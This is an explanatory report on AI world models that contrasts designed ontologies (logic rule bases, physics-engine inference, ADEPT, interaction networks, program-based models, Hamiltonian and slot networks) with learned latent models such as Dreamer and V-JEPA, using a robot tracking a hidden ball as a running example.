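# Hardcoded ontologies versus learned world models in AI systems

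## What is an ontology, and what does it mean to build one in or learn it?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has to describe the world in some terms to predict it or act on it. The system's ontology is the set of kinds of things, properties and states it uses in that description. A chess program represents a game in terms of pieces and squares. A warehouse robot might represent its surroundings as shelves, parcels and distances, or only as a long list of numbers computed from its camera image. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists, but in AI the word refers only to what one system's description contains. A hardcoded ontology is written into the system by its designers, while a learned ontology is formed by the system from data.

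A robot with a camera is in a room with a ball, a screen and an open box. The ball rolls behind the screen. Later, somebody drops it into the box, and the robot's job is to keep it there. While the screen hides the ball, a system that uses only the current camera image loses track of it. To predict that the ball will come out at the far edge, the system must keep information from earlier images that serves the same purpose as the statement "there is a ball behind the screen, moving right". How the system represents that information depends on its ontology, as does what "ball" and "in the box" can refer to when an engineer specifies the robot's job.

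### The part that predicts

A world model is the part of a system that predicts how the world will change, including as a result of the system's own actions. The world model is worth distinguishing from the ontology, although de Blanc (2011) uses the two words interchangeably in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Two robots could share an ontology of balls, boxes and positions but have different world models, if one model predicts that a rolling ball never stops and the other predicts that friction stops it.

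In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from rewards, "world model" has a fairly exact meaning. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *World Models*, define it as a learned function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state, together with a second function that predicts the reward. They add that such a model need not be a complete ontology of reality. It only has to capture what matters for prediction and control, so the robot's model can leave out the colour of the ball if colour never affects where the ball goes.

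Others use the term "world model" differently. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), from World Labs, a company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, sorts current products called world models by their output. For the ball, a renderer would produce video frames, a simulator would produce the ball's position and velocity, and a planner would produce the robot's next movement. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, instead distinguishes models built mainly to understand the present situation from models built mainly to forecast. It argues that understanding should come first, because a model can generate plausible futures and still miss the hidden facts that control depends on.

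Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use "world model" in a different sense. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require that the network's internal activity contain a representation of the state of the world that some simple function can extract. They do not require the network to predict what actions will do. A system can therefore have a world model in either sense without having one in the other. For example, a lookup table that lists the next board for every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe predicts perfectly, but Li and colleagues would not say that it has a model of the game.

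This report uses "world model" in the predictive sense. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun similarly defines a world model as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". He also says the term is fast becoming a buzzword.

### Four ways to represent the ball

The most thoroughly hardcoded option is a rule base, a collection of statements in formal logic from which a program draws conclusions. *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information*, by Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue, presents one for objects in boxes, bags and cups. It has 6 sorts of entity, 107 other symbols, 78 definitions and 72 axioms. The ball is a symbol, say Ball1, and everything the system represents about it is a sentence containing that symbol. The axioms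 imply that if a rigid, closed container holds an object at one time, it holds that object at every later time. So if Ball1 is in Box1, and Box1 is rigid and closed, the ball will still be inside after somebody carries the box across the room. This inference doesn't require the ball's size, weight or shape. The system can also infer that if the ball was in the closed box and now is not, the box was not rigid.

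Writing the theory was laborious, and the result is somewhat brittle. It took about three person-months to write, and it needs a 300-step proof to show that an agent can drop a small object into an open container and pull its hand out without bringing the object along. The rules do not in general predict where a dropped ball will come to rest. Objects in the theory last forever and cannot be parts of one another, so there is no obvious way to describe a ball splitting in two. The original theory was a set of axioms on paper, with a theorem prover to check sample inferences. Zeng and Davis (2022), in *Physical Reasoning in an Open World*, later built a working reasoner for a toy world of containers in the logic-programming language Prolog.

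A physics simulator stores the ball as a record of its radius, mass, position and velocity. At each time step, the program applies laws of motion that its programmers wrote, moves the ball a little and checks for collisions. The simulator computes with positions rather than images, so it handles a ball behind a screen like any other. To check whether the ball is in the box, it runs a geometric test on the coordinates. But the simulator can't start until it has all its numbers, and something else has to extract them from the camera image. Davis and colleagues give the example of somebody shaking a closed can half full of sand. Their rules almost immediately yield the conclusion that the sand stays in the can, whereas a pure simulation needs the shape and starting position of every grain and has to trace every collision between them.

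Learned systems start from pixels. An encoder is the network that turns observations into a latent state, which is the set of internal numbers a learned model uses to describe a situation. A predictor is the network that predicts missing or future latent states. In one influential early system that Zidan and colleagues describe, the encoder compressed each image of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers. Nobody labels these numbers. Training adjusts the networks until they predict well, and whatever the numbers then stand for is the learned ontology.

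Designers can still impose some structure on the latent state. In a slot network, they divide it into a fixed number of vectors, called slots, each meant to represent one object. After training, one slot may follow the ball, another the box and another the screen, and the ball's slot can persist while the ball is out of sight. The numbers within each slot remain unlabelled. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* says that 3D and object-centric models, which include slot networks, are better at handling objects that pass behind one another, but that they need structured supervision and struggle with dynamic scenes.

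Without the slots, the latent state is a large array of numbers, with no part reserved for the ball. V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, has this kind of latent state. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes how its predictor fills in the representation of a hidden part of a video without a built-in list of objects. The array may contain information about the ball, but it may be spread over many numbers and mixed with information about the lighting and the floor.

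To find out, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a given fact, such as "the ball is behind the screen", from the latent state. For a quantity such as position, they use a small regression instead. The probe has to be simple, and is usually linear, because a complex one might compute the fact instead of reading it out. Li and colleagues also check whether an equally simple probe can read the same fact from the raw input. If it can, finding the fact in the latent state reveals little about what the network has learned.

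A probe can show that a fact is present in the latent state, but not that the system makes good use of it. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), linear probes recovered the true state of a simulated pushing task about equally well from four versions of a learned model, with an R² of roughly 0.9, where 1 is perfect. However, the four versions' success rates on the task ranged from 49% to 93%.

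### From hardcoded to learned

"Hardcoded" and "learned" are the ends of a range. At any point along it, designers contribute built-in priors, which are assumptions about the world that they fix in the architecture or code before any learning. Machine-learning papers also call these "inductive biases". For example, a simulator's programmers can write in the laws of motion and let the program estimate the ball's mass and friction from video. The designers of a slot network hardcode the form of the ontology by deciding that the world comes in, say, at most eight separable pieces, and the network learns the content in training, such as whether a piece is a ball, a shadow or half a box.

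de Blanc suggests another arrangement of this sort, in which a programmer writes down a whole family of possible ontologies and the agent holds a probability for each of them. The agent can then revise its view of what the world contains, but only within the family.

V-JEPA has built-in priors too, though very general ones. Garrido and colleagues place it between models with hand-coded objects and models that predict raw pixels. Its designers made it predict in an abstract representation, as the hand-coded models do, but left the representation to be learned in training. It is therefore usually more useful to ask which assumptions the designers fixed, and what happens when one of them is false, than to ask whether a system's ontology is hardcoded. For example, if nine objects enter the room, a network with eight slots has to merge two of them or drop one.

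Both sides of the argument appeal to infants. Spelke's *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) sets out the core knowledge hypothesis, which holds that humans have at least six systems, functional at birth, for representing places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry, and that young infants already represent objects that have moved fully out of view. Garrido and colleagues note that models with hand-coded objects can serve as a computational version of this hypothesis, and they present V-JEPA as evidence that a machine can do without such hardwiring. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) dispute the hypothesis, objecting that calling these systems innate leaves unexplained how they develop.

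### Stating the goal

One standard way to specify the robot's job is with a utility function, which assigns each state of the world, as the agent represents it, a number for how good it is. The function could assign 1 to every state in which the ball is in the box and 0 to every other state. If the world model gives the ball a 90% chance of staying in the box when the robot closes the lid and a 60% chance when it does nothing, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.6, so the robot closes the lid.

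How easily an engineer can specify a goal depends on how the agent represents the world. In the rule base or the simulator, the engineer can write the utility function in a line, because the ontology contains a ball and a box. In the slot network, the engineer first has to find out which slot represents the ball. An unlabelled latent state has no terms for the ball or the box, so the engineer can't write the rule directly. The engineer can train a probe for "ball in box" and reward its output, but this defines the goal by the probe's output, so a state that the probe misclassifies as "ball in box" scores as well as one with the ball in the box. de Blanc makes the general point that programmers can assign utilities by hand only if they can understand the ontology, which is typical for one they designed but far from certain for one the agent learned.

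An ontology shift is a change in the concepts or internal representation a system uses to describe the world, and it can cause problems even if the original ontology was readable. Suppose engineers replace the simulator's ball record with a finer model made of particles. Predictions improve, and the model can handle a dented or broken ball. But the new model contains no ball, so the old utility function has no value for any of its states until somebody decides which particles count as the ball and how many of them must be inside the box. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. A learned system may also go through a shift without anyone replacing anything, if further training moves the information about the ball to different numbers and the old probe still reads the original ones.

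We can thus compare hardcoded and learned ontologies by asking which kind of system predicts the world better and which kind lets a person state a goal that keeps its meaning. The two questions may have different answers. De Blanc, whose argument favours designed ontologies for stating goals, also holds that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. If that is right, the systems whose goals are easiest to write down may be the ones that people have most reason to replace.

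## How do systems with built-in objects or physics work?

The most complete way to build in an ontology is to write down everything the system needs to know. In *The Naive Physics Manifesto* (1978), the computer scientist Patrick Hayes proposed that researchers express much of everyday physical knowledge, such as the fact that unsupported objects fall, in formal logic. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, applied a similar method to common sense in general, and its staff wrote millions of assertions over the following decades. In such a rule base, people supply both the kinds of things that exist and the rules about them.

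Neither effort came close to covering everyday knowledge. Everyday concepts depend on each other, so a rule about boxes soon needs rules about shape, support, openings and time. Most rules also have exceptions (a helium balloon doesn't fall when released), and a person has to think of each one. Davis and colleagues' theory of containers is long but covers only a small part of the subject. Axioms of this kind are also poor at estimating likelihoods. They can imply that the ball behind the screen still exists, but not that it will probably come out within two seconds.

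### Running a physics engine many times

A physics engine, the program that moves objects in a video game, can estimate how likely different outcomes are if it runs repeatedly on slightly different inputs. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine" that runs approximate, probabilistic simulations. They reported that one such model fits human data from five different tasks. Their theory was about human thinking, but the method also works in machines.

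Suppose the program estimates the ball's speed from a camera image at about 1 metre per second, and the screen is 2 metres wide. The program draws 100 speeds from a range around that estimate and runs the engine once for each. If the ball comes out within two seconds in 50 of the runs, the program estimates a 50% chance of that happening. *Inferring Mass In Complex Scenes* (2016) attributes the randomness to noisy perception and imperfect knowledge of the scene. The simulations are approximate because they solve Newton's equations step by step rather than exactly.

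The same engine can infer properties that no camera shows. If a forklift starts to tip over as it lifts a container, the container is probably heavy, because with a light one the forklift would probably have stayed upright. By Bayes' rule,

p(mass | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | mass) × p(mass)

and the engine supplies the first factor on the right, as the share of runs with that mass that end the way the real event did. Wu, Yildirim and colleagues (2015), in *Galileo*, applied this idea to real videos. Their program contains a 3D physics engine and a fixed list of properties for each object, including mass, position, shape and friction. It searches for values whose simulations match the video.

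In these systems, designers specify the kinds of objects, their properties and the laws they follow, and the program infers only the values of those properties. It can't infer a property that the designers left out. If a magnet under the floor bends a rolling ball's path and the physics engine doesn't include magnetism, the program can only account for the bend by inferring a strange value for something else, such as friction.

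### The hidden ball in ADEPT

In *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019) introduced ADEPT, which combines a physics engine with a learned vision system that finds the objects for it. They designed ADEPT partly as a model of how infants represent hidden objects.

When the ball is in view, one network divides the image into segments, ideally one per object. A second network takes each segment, together with a few recent frames, and outputs the object's type, size, location, velocity and rotation in a format that the designers chose. They deliberately kept the format coarse, with only two types of shape: a large thin cuboid, typically for screens, and an ellipsoid for everything else. Discarding most of the detail of an object's shape helps the network handle shapes that were not in its training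 data. Only this perception part of the system is trained, on videos of objects moving without collisions or impossible events.

ADEPT then tracks the ball with a particle filter. A particle here is one complete guess about the scene, such as "a screen here, and a ball there moving right at this speed", and the filter keeps many of them, each with a weight. At every time step the program does the following:

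1. It moves each particle forward with a physics engine that includes some randomness.
2. It compares each particle with the new image, by matching the objects and measuring how far their silhouettes overlap.
3. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the new image given that particle, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. It redraws the set of particles in proportion to weight, so that good guesses multiply and bad ones die out.

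When the ball goes behind the screen, it disappears from the image. The comparison allows for objects that a screen would hide, so a particle that places the ball there is not penalized. The engine keeps moving the ball in every particle. The ball's speed differs slightly between particles, so its predicted positions spread out over time, reflecting the growing uncertainty about where it is.

Then the screen comes down and there is no ball behind it. Balls never vanish in an ordinary physics engine, so every particle would still contain one and none would match the image. Smith and colleagues therefore added a step that very occasionally randomly changes an object's velocity or whether it exists. This removes the ball from a few particles, which then match the image.

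The program measures surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the particles together gave to the new observation:

surprise at time t = −log p(observation at t | earlier observations)

Suppose that 99% of the weight is on particles with a ball where the screen used to be and 1% is on particles without one. Each particle gives an image a probability of 1 if it matches and 0.001 if it does not. If the ball is there, the total probability is about 0.99 and the surprise is 0.01. If the floor is empty, the probability is about 0.011 and the surprise is 4.5. The system registers a violation and revises its estimate, so the particles without a ball then hold about 91% of the weight and an empty floor in the next image causes little surprise. The score for the whole video is its highest surprise value.

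In tests with a vanishing object, ADEPT gave the impossible video the higher score in 83% of comparisons with a matched possible one. Three neural networks without built-in objects got 50–52%, which is chance level. But one of those networks beat ADEPT on videos in which a screen rotates through a solid object and back.

The system's failures come from the parts that people wrote. In one test, an object ended up on the far side of a solid wall. The perception network located the object correctly, but the particles kept it on the near side. The formula for comparing particles with images measures straight-line distance, regardless of any wall in between. A short jump through the wall therefore counted as a small perception error, and surprise stayed low.

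The box would cause a different problem. ADEPT approximates everything except screens as an ellipsoid, which has no hollow interior. If the perception network segments the open box as one object, the particles contain a solid lump in its place, and the system can't represent the robot's goal of keeping the ball in the box. ADEPT can follow a ball behind a screen because its designers anticipated screens.

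ADEPT was followed by PLATO, a 2022 system that learned its expectations from inputs already divided into objects, and by video trackers that several groups trained to follow objects through full occlusion (Xie and Alanwar, *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, 2026). These later systems relied less on handwritten physics and more on training.

### Learning the laws for given objects

Designers can also fix the objects and leave the laws to be learned. Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, did this with two small neural networks. The first, f_R, takes a pair of objects and the relation between them and returns the effect of one on the other. The second, f_O, takes one object and the sum of all the effects on it and predicts what the object does next. For a relation k from object i to object j,

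eₖ = f_R(oᵢ, oⱼ, rₖ)

pⱼ = f_O(oⱼ, xⱼ, Σ eₖ)

Here oᵢ and oⱼ are the states of the objects, such as position, velocity and mass, and rₖ describes the relation, such as the stiffness of a spring. The sum runs over all relations that act on object j, and xⱼ is any outside influence, such as gravity. The prediction pⱼ was the object's next velocity in most of the experiments. The program then uses that velocity to update the position and repeats the calculation.

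The network applies the same f_R to every pair of objects and the same f_O to every object. A sum can take any number of terms in any order. A network trained on six balls therefore runs on nine without changes.

Battaglia and colleagues tested this with simulated balls bouncing in a box, where the walls were represented as objects too heavy to move. The task is harder than it sounds because each ball collides with something in fewer than 1% of time steps and otherwise moves in a straight line. The network's predicted velocities had a mean squared error of 0.0020, against 0.074 for assuming that velocity never changes. When they removed f_R, the error rose back to 0.074, so practically all of the gain came from modelling the pairs. A network trained on six balls had an error of 0.004 when tested on nine, about twice that of a network trained on nine but still far below the error from assuming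 constant velocity.

The experiments had no camera. The simulator supplied a complete table of objects and relations, so a ball behind a screen would still have a row in the table. No operation adds or removes rows during a run. The paper lists a perceptual front end as future work. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) places later object-centric models in the same line of work, including some that predict slots over long periods and others that separate an object's own motion from its interactions.

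### Learning the laws as a program

An interaction network stores the laws it learns in the weights of f_R and f_O, which people cannot read. Some newer systems express the laws as code instead, usually written by a large language model. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes an early example from 2024, in which the language model repeatedly edits a program that models the environment, and a search procedure keeps the versions that best explain recorded events.

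Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, split the task into hundreds of small programs. Each is a Python function for one regularity. One of them, for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, amounts to "if the player stands on a conveyor belt and presses nothing, set horizontal velocity to −1". PoE stands for "product of experts", where an expert is one of these programs, and the system combines them by multiplication:

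p(next observation | history) ∝ Πᵢ pᵢ(next observation | history)^θᵢ

To turn a program into a probability distribution pᵢ, the system puts a peak at the value the program sets and a little probability on all other values. If the program sets no value, the distribution is flat and multiplying by it changes nothing, so a rule about conveyor belts has no influence when the player is on a ladder. The exponent θᵢ is a learned weight. A high weight sharpens the peak, and a weight of zero removes the rule's influence.

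To learn a game, the system has the language model (GPT-4o, from 2024) read a short stretch of play as text, propose causes for what changed, and turn each cause into a function. An optimiser then fits the functions' weights to make the observed play as probable as possible. The system deletes functions with a weight below 0.01 and repeats these steps when new observations arrive. It needs under 1,000 frames of demonstration per game. With a planner attached, it scored 100 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where a standard reinforcement-learning method still had zero after 20 million steps. In Pong, the standard method scored far higher than the system after the same number of steps.

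Much of the ontology is built in, even though the rules may be learned. Piriyakulkij and colleagues wrote the classes for objects and the test for whether two objects touch. The list of objects in each frame came from a detector that reads the game's memory. They had to correct the detector by hand for each game, so they tested only two games. The object names probably add knowledge too, because a language model can connect the word "ladder" with what ladders do. These associations can mislead as well as help. An earlier system in their comparison, which writes a single program, wrongly gave the player in Montezuma's Revenge the ability to fire bullets.

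PoE-World's functions can take the whole history as input, not only the latest frame, so one of them could compute the position of the ball behind the screen from when it disappeared and how fast it was moving. But the language model has to write that function, whereas ADEPT's engine computes the position automatically.

The choice of programming language is also a built-in prior. *Finite Automata Extraction* (2025) learns programs from gameplay video in a special-purpose language called Retro Coder, so its models can only include rules that Retro Coder can express. PoE-World uses Python, which can express any computation, so its tighter limit is the detector's list of objects.

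*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) adds a check before the system accepts a program. The accepted programs reproduced their environments bit for bit, while the errors of learned dynamics grew over time. A language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, failed when it had to write more than about eight interacting rules as a single program. A larger model could presumably handle more, and splitting the program up, as PoE-World does, is another way around the limit. The paper lists getting from camera images to symbols as future work.

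### Building in a conservation law

A designer may be unsure what the objects are and still be confident about a general law. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, built in the assumption that some quantity like energy stays constant, and let the network learn which quantity. They started from a nineteenth-century formulation of mechanics in which q stands for position, p for momentum and H(q, p) for the total energy. Hamilton's equations give the motion:

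dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For a weight on a spring, with the constants set to 1, H = ½q² + ½p². The equations then become dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q, so the weight swings back and forth.

An ordinary network would take q and p and output the two rates of change directly. A Hamiltonian network outputs a single number, H, and the program differentiates it to get the rates. Training minimises the gap between these rates and the observed ones:

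loss = (∂H/∂p − dq/dt)² + (∂H/∂q + dp/dt)²

Energy conservation then follows from the chain rule:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt) = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

This holds for any function H, so even an untrained network conserves its own H, apart from small rounding errors in the simulation. Training makes H resemble the real energy.

On the frictionless spring, the Hamiltonian network and an ordinary one predicted single steps about equally well, but over long simulations the ordinary network's energy error was more than 400 times larger. Small mistakes pushed its simulated spring steadily towards the wrong energy. Greydanus and colleagues also trained a version of the Hamiltonian network on images of a pendulum. An encoder compressed the images to two numbers, and an extra loss term made one behave like the rate of change of the other. Designers can therefore build positions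 and momenta into a latent state even when nobody measures them.

But most everyday motion doesn't conserve energy, as the Hamiltonian network assumes. A real pendulum slowly loses energy to friction, and on data from one, the network's test error was nearly three times that of an ordinary network (0.0060 against 0.0022). Its energy error over long runs was still much lower, so a slightly false law can be better than none for some purposes. It would be worse than none for a ball that rolls to a stop behind the screen, because the network can't represent the stopping and would predict that the ball comes out. Greydanus and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and say that friction would need a separate model. Later dissipative versions of the network add a second learned function for the energy that the system loses.

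### Slots and how they compete

Slot networks build in the least structure of the systems here, since their designers fix little more than the number of parts. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced slot attention, the method that made these networks popular.

An encoder first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing a small area. The slots begin as random vectors from a distribution that the network learns. Then, for each feature i and slot j, the network computes a score M(i, j) for how well the two match, and converts the scores into shares:

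share(i, j) = exp M(i, j) / Σₗ exp M(i, l)

The sum runs over all slots l, so the shares of any one feature add up to 1, and a slot can gain a larger share only if the others lose some. Locatello and colleagues call this competition. For example, if three slots have scores of 2, 0 and 0 for a feature from the middle of the ball, the first slot gets 79% of the feature and the others get 11% each. The network then updates each slot using an average of the features, weighted by the slot's shares. This makes the first slot more like the ball, so its scores for this feature and the ball's other features tend to rise. If its score for this feature rises to 4 and the other slots' scores stay at 0, its share becomes 96%. Locatello and colleagues repeat the cycle three times, after which each slot has usually settled on one region.

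In the version that learns without labels, a decoder turns each slot separately into a partial picture with a mask, then merges the pictures. The result is compared with the original image. Nothing in this process specifies what an object is. Slots come to match objects because an object is a convenient unit for redrawing a scene, but a shadow or a patch of background may be equally convenient.

The original method worked on single still images, so a ball behind a screen had no features and no slot. Later versions handle video by starting each frame's slots from those of the previous frame. *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) uses such a version for simulated robots and adds a predictor that computes the next slots from the earlier slots and the robot's actions. The ball's slot can then carry information forward while the ball is hidden, although the equations don't guarantee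 it. During that time, the slot receives no features from the ball and may pick up features of the screen instead. Slots also have no dependable order, so *Slot-MPC* has to match them by similarity before comparing a predicted scene with a goal image.

### When the built-in ontology is wrong

Liquids have long been hard to represent as objects. If someone pours a glass of water into a lake, the water from the glass is no longer a separate thing. In later work Hayes identified a body of liquid by the space that contains it, which works for coffee in a cup but needs additional rules for a spill. ADEPT has no category for bodies of liquid. It would record a puddle as an ellipsoid, and its physics engine would predict that the ellipsoid keeps its shape, so ordinary spreading could register as a violation.

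A common solution is to represent a material such as string or sand as many small particles. Battaglia and colleagues represented a string as 15 point masses joined by springs. The same approach could work for a pile of sand, but the amount of computation rises quickly if every grain may touch every other. With n objects there are n(n − 1) directed relations, which is 30 for six balls and about 100 million for 10,000 grains. Battaglia and colleagues suggest skipping interactions that have a negligible effect. That would reduce the computation, but the model would still represent only individual grains, so a goal could not refer to the pile.

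Suppose the ball breaks in half behind the screen. Each of ADEPT's particles contains one ball, and its engine has no operation for breaking. When the screen comes down, the closest explanation is that one object is still there and another has appeared from nowhere, so a normal event would look much like one of the impossible events in its tests. A high surprise score would show that something is wrong, but not whether the event was impossible or the system just lacks a concept for it. PoE-World could do better because its functions can delete an object and create new ones, but it would still need a detector with a category for half a ball.

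Slot-based systems can have trouble when the number of slots doesn't match the number of objects. In the earlier case of nine objects and eight slots, the shares of each feature must add up to 1, so the ninth object's features have to go to slots that are already in use. The ball and the box might then share one vector, and a rule that compares their slots would have only one to work with. Locatello and colleagues designed the method so that users can raise the number of slots after training, which removes the hard limit. However, the equations also allow one object to be split between two slots when there are slots to spare, so somebody still has to choose a suitable number before knowing what will be in the room.

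## How do systems learn a model of the world from data?

A system can also learn to predict the world without handwritten objects, laws of motion or slots. Researchers usually hide part of a recording, have a network predict the hidden part from the rest, and adjust the network to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the data, because the recording contains the right answer. Researchers call this self-supervised learning.

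Designers still have to choose what the network predicts. The target can be the pixels of the video, a latent state that the system updates as it acts, or a representation computed by another network. This choice affects which facts about the scene end up in the learned ontology.

### Predicting pixels or tokens

The most direct method is to predict pixels. VideoMAE cuts a short clip into small blocks called patches, removes most of them and trains a network to fill in the missing pixel values. Training reduces the loss, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and true pixel values. Garrido and colleagues use its successor, VideoMAEv2, as their example of a pixel-prediction model.

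Squared error works badly when the future is uncertain. Suppose a white ball (pixel value 1) on a black floor (0) is equally likely to appear at the left or right edge of the screen. If the network predicts the ball at one edge, its expected squared error for a pixel at either edge is 0.5. If it predicts a pixel value of 0.5 at both edges, the error is 0.25. Training therefore favours a picture of two grey balls, an outcome that never happens.

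Video generators avoid this by sampling one possible future at a time. Many of them are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In the version that Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, build on, the program mixes each training example with random noise,

mixture = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × data

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the network learns which direction leads from the noise to the data. To generate a video, the program starts from pure noise and moves in the predicted direction over several steps. Each run ends in one sharp outcome, so the ball may come out on the left in one run and on the right in the next.

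Generating every pixel this way takes a lot of computation, so most large generators first compress the video into tokens. Each token describes a small block of video, using either a short list of numbers or an entry from a fixed vocabulary. Cosmos, from the chip company Nvidia, does this. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Cosmos with 7 billion parameters, trained on 20 million hours of video. A decoder turns the predicted tokens back into pixels, so the tokens have to preserve most of what is visible, including details that don't matter.

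By itself, this version of Cosmos continues a video without information about what a robot will do next. Assran and colleagues trained it further on recordings of a robot arm and data on the arm's movements before using it to choose actions. As far as they knew, nobody had previously reported using Cosmos to control a robot.

### The latent state in Dreamer

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn a world model from their own experience and then practise in situations the model simulates. *KAN-Dreamer* traces Dreamer's central component, the recurrent state-space model, to a 2019 system called PlaNet. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, which learned over 150 tasks with the same settings.

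Dreamer 3's latent state has two parts. The first, h, is a running memory. The second, z, describes the present moment, and the system draws it at random from a probability distribution. At each time step, the program does the following:

1. It computes the new memory hₜ from the old memory, the old z and the last action.
2. A predictor outputs a distribution p(zₜ | hₜ) from the memory alone, before using the new image.
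3. An encoder outputs a second distribution q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), using the new image xₜ as well.
4. A decoder tries to redraw the image from hₜ and zₜ.

Training encourages the network to keep information about the ball in its latent state while the ball is hidden behind the screen. If the ball comes out and the latent state no longer contains anything about it, the predictor's distribution will differ sharply from the encoder's. The program measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the encoder assigns probability 1 to the ball having come out and the predictor assigned it 1%, the divergence is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, much like the surprise score in ADEPT. But this only works if hidden balls reappear often enough in the agent's experience.

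The full loss adds up three terms:

loss = prediction + dynamics + 0.1 × representation

dynamics = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

representation = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

The prediction term measures the error in redrawing the image, predicting the reward, and predicting whether the episode continues. The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats whatever is inside the brackets as fixed. The dynamics term therefore adjusts the predictor and the memory to match the encoder, and the representation term adjusts the encoder to make z easier to predict. If z carried no information, it would be perfectly predictable but useless. Hafner and colleagues discourage this by using the "max" to ignore differences below 1, so that training can focus on redrawing the image.

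While the model learns, another network learns which actions to take by practising on predicted latent states, without generating images. Hafner and colleagues also tested which part of the loss shapes the latent state. Performance depended mostly on redrawing the image and much less on predicting rewards, so the learned ontology mainly reflects what is needed to redraw the image. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) points out that the agent can therefore end up representing detailed visual information that is irrelevant to its task. If the robot's room has a patterned carpet, the carpet may take up more of the latent state than the ball.

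Dreamer 4, the newest version, replaces the recurrent model with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. A tokenizer compresses each frame into tokens, and a second network predicts the next frame's tokens from earlier tokens and actions by removing noise in four steps. Hafner and colleagues found that small errors built up over long videos when this network predicted the direction from noise to data, so they had it predict the clean tokens instead. The network needs recorded actions for only a small part of its training video. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn purely from recordings how to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

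A transformer can look up earlier frames directly instead of compressing the past into one running memory, but only if those frames fall within its window. Researchers haven't settled on one design. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs experiments on three models related to Dreamer, one with a recurrent memory, one with a transformer, and one with a structured state-space model, which is another way to carry information over long sequences.

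### Predicting a representation

The third approach drops the requirement to redraw the image. In 2022, LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which both the input and the target of the prediction are latent representations. V-JEPA applies this to video. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, start from a simple loss:

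loss = ‖P(E(x), Δ) − E(y)‖₁

Here x is the visible part of a clip, y is the hidden part, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. Δ gives the predictor the positions of the hidden patches in space and time. The bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences.

A system can minimize this loss without representing anything about the videos. If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every video, such as all zeros, the predictor can output them too, and the loss is exactly 0. Researchers call this collapse. A model that predicts pixels can't collapse in the same way, because its targets are the real pixels, which it can't change.

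Bardes and colleagues prevent collapse with a second copy of the encoder, Ē, which supplies the targets:

loss = ‖P(E(x), Δ) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

The stop-gradient means that training can't lower the loss by making the targets easier. After each training step, the program moves the copy a little towards the current encoder:

Ē ← m × Ē + (1 − m) × E

With m = 0.999, for example, each update moves every weight in the copy 0.1% of the way toward the matching weight in the encoder. The targets therefore improve as the encoder does, but slowly.

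It is less clear why this works, but Bardes and colleagues adapt an earlier explanation. When error is measured by absolute differences, the best prediction is the median of the targets compatible with the visible video, and the remaining error depends on how widely those targets are spread around it. If the predictor is always close to this optimum, the encoder can reduce the error only by capturing more information about the visible video. The slow copy is supposed to keep the predictor close to the optimum. However, a constant output for every video still gives a loss of 0, so the method discourages collapse but does not rule it out. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *LeWorldModel* that the theory remains limited, since training with a slow copy and a stop-gradient does not generally minimise any well-defined objective.

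Neighbouring video frames are so similar that a network could fill in a small masked area by copying from the previous frame. Bardes and colleagues therefore hide the same areas in every frame of the clip. Some masks combine eight blocks that each cover about 15% of the frame, and others combine two blocks that each cover about 70%. On average, the masks hide about 90% of the video. The slow copy of the encoder processes the entire clip, but only its outputs for the hidden positions serve as targets, so each target also reflects what surrounds it.

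V-JEPA 2 keeps this loss but uses more training data (22 million samples) and a larger encoder (up to 1 billion parameters). A later version, V-JEPA 2.1, adds a second loss for the visible positions. According to *Human-JEPA* (2026), this second loss gives the model detailed features for each patch.

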